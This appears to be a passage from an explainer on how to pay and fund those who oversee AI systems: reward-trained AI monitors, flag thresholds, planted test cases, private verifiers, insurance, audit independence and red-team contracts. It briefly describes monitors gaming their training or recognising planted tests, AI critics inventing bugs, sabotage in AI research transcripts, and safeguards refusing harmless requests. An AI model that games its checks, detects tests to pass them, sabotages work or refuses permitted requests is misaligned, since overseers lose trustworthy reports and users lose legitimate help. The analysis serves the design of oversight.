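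Developers can also train an AI model to do the monitoring, using a reward in place of a fee. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained two small models to judge short Python programs, half of which contained a bug. The answer "correct" always earned a fixed reward. The answer "buggy" earned a reward only if the model supplied an input and a checker confirmed that it made the program fail. Otherwise it earned nothing.

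One experiment trained two models with different ratios between the expected reward for trying to prove a bug in a buggy program and the sure reward for calling that program correct. At a ratio of 0.95, both models almost stopped reporting bugs. At a ratio of 2, they still recognised 79% and 78% of the correct programs, about as many as before this training. At a ratio of 3, they caught most of the bugs but recognised only 45% and 52% of the correct programs.

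An overseer that only maximised its pay would not have made those wrongful flags, since calling a correct program correct paid more. The models made them because training generalises, so learning to flag buggy programs also made a model more likely to flag correct ones. One model trained only on buggy programs ended up calling every correct program buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov ran each setting only once per model, so the exact figures may not hold for larger monitors.

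A reward for catches can also be too small. *VULPO* (2025) found that security flaws were harder to judge than safe code, and that raising the reward for correctly spotting them reduced the model's tendency to game its training. Developers therefore need to test a trained monitor on many harmless cases as well as harmful ones. A human reviewer may also help. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites earlier work by McAleese and colleagues, who found that AI critics caught more bugs than unaided people but also invented some. They also found that people working with a critic invented fewer bugs than the critic did alone.

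There is little evidence on how bonuses affect people who check AI work. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) collected 104 audits from 25 people but paid no bonus for catching sabotage, partly to avoid encouraging hard-to-spot bad behaviour. It did not compare ways of paying.

### What a bonus does to the rest of the job

A client can easily count flags and confirmed catches, but has much more trouble measuring whether a monitor noticed a new kind of harm, explained a doubtful case properly or admitted a mistake. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed that paying people for the work that is easy to measure can lead them to neglect the rest.

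One of their examples is a builder renovating a house. The builder divides the day between t₁ hours of careful work, which the owner can't measure, and t₂ hours spent on finishing quickly, which the owner can. The burden of this effort on the builder is C(t₁ + t₂), so an hour of either is equally tiring. If the owner pays a fixed sum plus a bonus α for speed, only the hours spent on speed raise the builder's pay, so for any α above zero the builder spends no time on care. If a careless job is worthless, the owner does best to set α at zero, even though speed is valuable and easy to measure. The builder then has no financial reason to prefer either task and can follow the owner's instructions.

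Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that most people will do a certain amount of work willingly and need extra pay only to go beyond it. They are replying to people who favour bonuses and object that a fixed wage gives nobody a reason to work hard. Suppose an analyst at a monitoring firm works 40 hours a week on a salary and would work 50 with a bonus for each catch. The client gets ten more hours, but in the model the analyst spends all 50 looking for the kinds of harm that are quickest to find. Real analysts have some professional pride, so the shift would be less extreme.

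The objection is stronger when the client hires a firm. A firm on a flat monthly fee can raise its profit by putting fewer analysts on the contract, even if each analyst is conscientious. Fixed pay therefore works only if the client can tell good monitoring from bad, in which case it can also pay a bonus for quality. Gujarat's assigned auditors, for example, earned a bonus for matching an independent measurement.

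Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. An AI company could pay one team a bonus for catching known attacks, and pay another a salary to look for new ones and review the wrongful flags.

### Changing who gains from a flag

Much of this doesn't involve bonuses. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes his move from models of pay for performance to a broader view, in which firms also rely heavily on other ways of steering their staff.

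Fixed funding removes the reward for wrongful flags, but it doesn't prevent careless ones. HMRC's salaried staff wrongly suspended Child Benefit for thousands of families because managers had moved a check to the end of the process.

Sending penalties elsewhere addresses a narrower problem, which is the overseer's gain from penalising doubtful cases. An AI company that suspends accounts for misuse and keeps their prepaid credit would gain less from suspending a doubtful account if it had to give that money to charity. Some American states have similarly sent forfeited property to schools, but police got around this by using the federal programme. The recipient may also come to depend on the money, as Michigan's legislators did when they used unemployment penalties to help balance the budget.

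The client can also stop the monitor from choosing its own threshold. Under the *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (2023), the Department of Health and Human Services publishes the list of substances and the level that counts as positive, so a laboratory can't produce more positives by lowering the cut-off.

Setting a fixed threshold is harder for AI monitoring than for drug testing, because a suspicion score of 0.8 may mean something different after a software update, while a given concentration of a drug means the same thing in every laboratory. After each update, the client would need to run the monitor on a fixed set of sessions and adjust the threshold until it flagged about the same share as before. The person who sets the threshold also needs to hear about both missed violations and false alarms. A security chief who would lose their job over one leak,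 and never hears from interrupted users, will probably choose a threshold that flags too many sessions, even if they earn nothing from the flags.

### Making mistakes cost something

Clawback with a penalty works badly when violations are very rare. Suppose the invented company pays $10 per flag, checks 5% of flags at random, and takes back the fee and charges a penalty for each wrongful flag it finds. By the earlier formula, the penalty has to reach $190 before the average wrongful flag stops earning money. With a $200 penalty, the monitor chooses the strict threshold, but 93% of its flags are still wrongful, so it earns only $200 a month, too little for any firm to take the contract.

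When harm is this rare, it makes more sense to treat each flag as a request for a closer look and to charge the monitor only if wrongful flags exceed an agreed number. Stopping a session or suspending an account should require stronger evidence.

Penalties also need someone willing to impose them. If Medicare's recovery auditors exceed the 10% limit on reversals at the first appeal, CMS puts them on a corrective plan that "could include" fewer record requests. In 2019 the auditors denied 35,000 claims and providers appealed almost 20,000, according to RACmonitor's *RAC Review Reveals Glaring Shortcomings*. Providers won 56% of those appeals at least in part, or roughly 11,000, which is nearly a third of all denials. The limit excludes some of these reversals, including claims that the provider corrected during the appeal, so the auditors may still have met it.

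A client can also take money back for violations that the overseer missed. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private regulators that governments pay to oversee AI companies. A good regulator costs 1 unit more to run than a bad one and catches 60% of unsafe companies, while a bad one catches none. Companies can see which kind of regulator they face and may act safely only when it is a good one.

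| Payment of 1.2 units | Good regulator, companies behave | Bad regulator, companies don't |
|---|---|---|
| Only for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| To everyone, whatever happens | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| To everyone, but taken back for a missed violation | 0.2 | 0 |

Only the last arrangement rewards a regulator for being good at its job. Paying per catch fails because a good regulator deters violations it would have been paid to catch. Polinsky makes a similar argument about private enforcers.

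However, the model assumes that the government eventually discovers what the regulator missed and that regulators never accuse a safe company. A real overseer that lost money only for misses could protect itself by flagging everyone.

None of the earlier cases tested paying overseers to find their own errors. A monitor that earned $3 for withdrawing a wrongful flag could raise wrongful flags in order to withdraw them, as people in Hanoi bred rats to collect a bounty. It is safer to waive the penalty for mistakes the monitor reports itself, or to pay a separate team to look for mistakes.

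### Finding the mistakes

Back-checks are much better at measuring wrongful flags than at finding missed harm. Checking 200 random flags would cost the invented company $1,000 and give a good estimate of how many flags are wrong. But at the strict threshold, the monitor misses 30 harmful sessions among the roughly 999,000 it doesn't flag. Checking a random sample of 10,000 of those would cost $50,000 and find, on average, 0.3 harmful sessions.

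Planted test cases get around this. The company could stage 100 harmful sessions and see how many the monitor catches. It should mix in harmless ones, because a monitor tested only on harmful cases can get a perfect score by flagging everything. In drug testing, federal agencies must send laboratories disguised samples amounting to at least 3% of the real ones, according to J. J. Keller's *Subpart J Blind Samples Submitted by an Agency*. About 75% of these must be negative and 15% positive.

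The client can use the scores to influence the threshold without paying for catches. For example, it could plant 100 harmful sessions and 1,000 ordinary harmless ones, and deduct $100 from a fixed fee for each harmful session the monitor misses.

| Deduction per harmless session flagged | Total at strict threshold | Total at loose threshold | Monitor prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $3,050 | $2,000 | Loose |
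| $200 | $3,200 | $5,000 | Strict |

The monitor may learn to recognise the tests, particularly if it is an AI model and the planted sessions end up in its training data. The tests also cover only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant. The client needs to keep changing the tests and to pay someone to look for harms they don't cover.

Published reversal rates let outsiders compare overseers, and can embarrass a careless one. But an overseer can keep its rate low by discouraging appeals. HHS avoids this by having doctors review positive lab results before anyone acts on them, and report twice a year on those they overturned. Published figures also need readers, and a RACmonitor writer found the 2019 Medicare data only by accident.

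For the invented company, the most sensible contract is probably a fixed fee with deductions for errors on planted cases, a threshold that the client sets, and random checks of real flags. The fee has to pay for enough analysts to do the work properly, or the monitor will have the same reason to cut corners that Gujarat's underpaid auditors had.

### Three ways to fund outside assessors

These contracts are designed for clients who want accurate answers. A developer that hires an assessor to examine its own models may prefer reassuring ones, and new laws could make this arrangement more common. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments require companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers.

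Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that verifiers would compete to be lenient. The government could revoke lenient verifiers' licences, but it would need enough expertise to check their technical judgements. Supporters want private verifiers largely because they think the government lacks that expertise.

One alternative is a shared fund. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that leading companies each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that none worked with the same company for too long. The fund would resemble the central pool in Gujarat, where assigned auditors reported far more truthfully.

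Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund, so contributions would probably be voluntary at first. If five companies paid $20 million each and one left over a harsh report, the fund would lose a fifth of its income. A compulsory levy like New York's would solve that problem. Even then, the fund would need back-checks, because an assessor that no developer can fire may still be careless.

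Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the risk pays for the resulting harm, and one that overestimates it may lose the customer to a cheaper rival. Both errors cost the insurer money, which is rare among the arrangements in these cases. LawAI points out that insurers also still gain from safety after they sell a policy, which is why car insurers offer safety training and track how customers drive. Weil notes that fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-safety tester, when electricity was new and dangerous.

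This works only for harm that an insurer can afford to cover. Suppose an insurer has $10 billion, and a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer can't lose more than its $10 billion. Its expected loss is therefore only $10 million a year, so its premium would reflect just 1% of the expected damage. Weil acknowledges this limit and wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and face liability for false ones, with public oversight of the most extreme risks.

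Insurers may also struggle with ordinary risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify this kind of information. Compulsory insurance would give insurers more power to demand access, but they would have a reason not to prove that a customer had already caused harm, since they would have to pay for it.

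*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules that would apply even if developers keep paying their auditors. Fees should not depend on results, and lead auditors should hold no direct stake in the company they audit. Staff who move between auditors and developers should face a cooling-off period. An audit firm should also avoid depending heavily on any one client. In other industries, the threshold for concern is often 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm would need at least ten clients to stay within 10%, and there are too few frontier developers for that. The paper suggests that AI auditors may need either a higher limit or additional work outside frontier AI.

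They accepted that these rules weren't enough and called for progress on other ways of paying by the end of 2026, but recommended no particular one because there was so little evidence. The proposals could work together. Insurers are well placed to judge frequent, affordable harms, while a compulsory fund makes more sense for catastrophes that no insurer could cover. Either would still need the rules on shares and job changes, since an assessor who hopes to work for the developer has a reason to be lenient, whoever pays for the assessment.

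### Paying red teams

Paying per finding is easier to justify for red teams, because their findings lead to repairs. If a red team reports a flaw that turns out not to matter, engineers lose a few hours, but nobody loses their benefits or their car. A bonus for findings also gives the team a reason to look hard, which partly offsets its wish to please the company that hired it.

A red team paid for the flaws it finds earns less for the same work as the system improves. Suppose the team spends 400 hours on a model and finds 20 flaws. After the developer fixes them, the team finds only four more in another 400 hours.

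| Terms | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 per flaw | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| $30,000 plus $500 per flaw | $40,000 | $32,000 |

Under the first contract, a good team would probably turn down the second test, although a thorough search that finds little is what the developer needs before a release. A fixed fee with a small bonus keeps the team interested.

A price list also has to define flaws in advance, so it draws testers towards variations on attacks the developer already knows. Brundage and colleagues think loosely structured red teaming remains essential for finding new kinds of failure. The developer could set aside some hours for open exploration with no bonus. It should also pay only once for each underlying weakness, or testers will split one discovery into several reports.

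Repairing a safeguard can also make it block harmless requests, so the developer could pay the same bonus for showing that a safeguard refuses a whole class of them, such as nurses' questions about drug overdoses.
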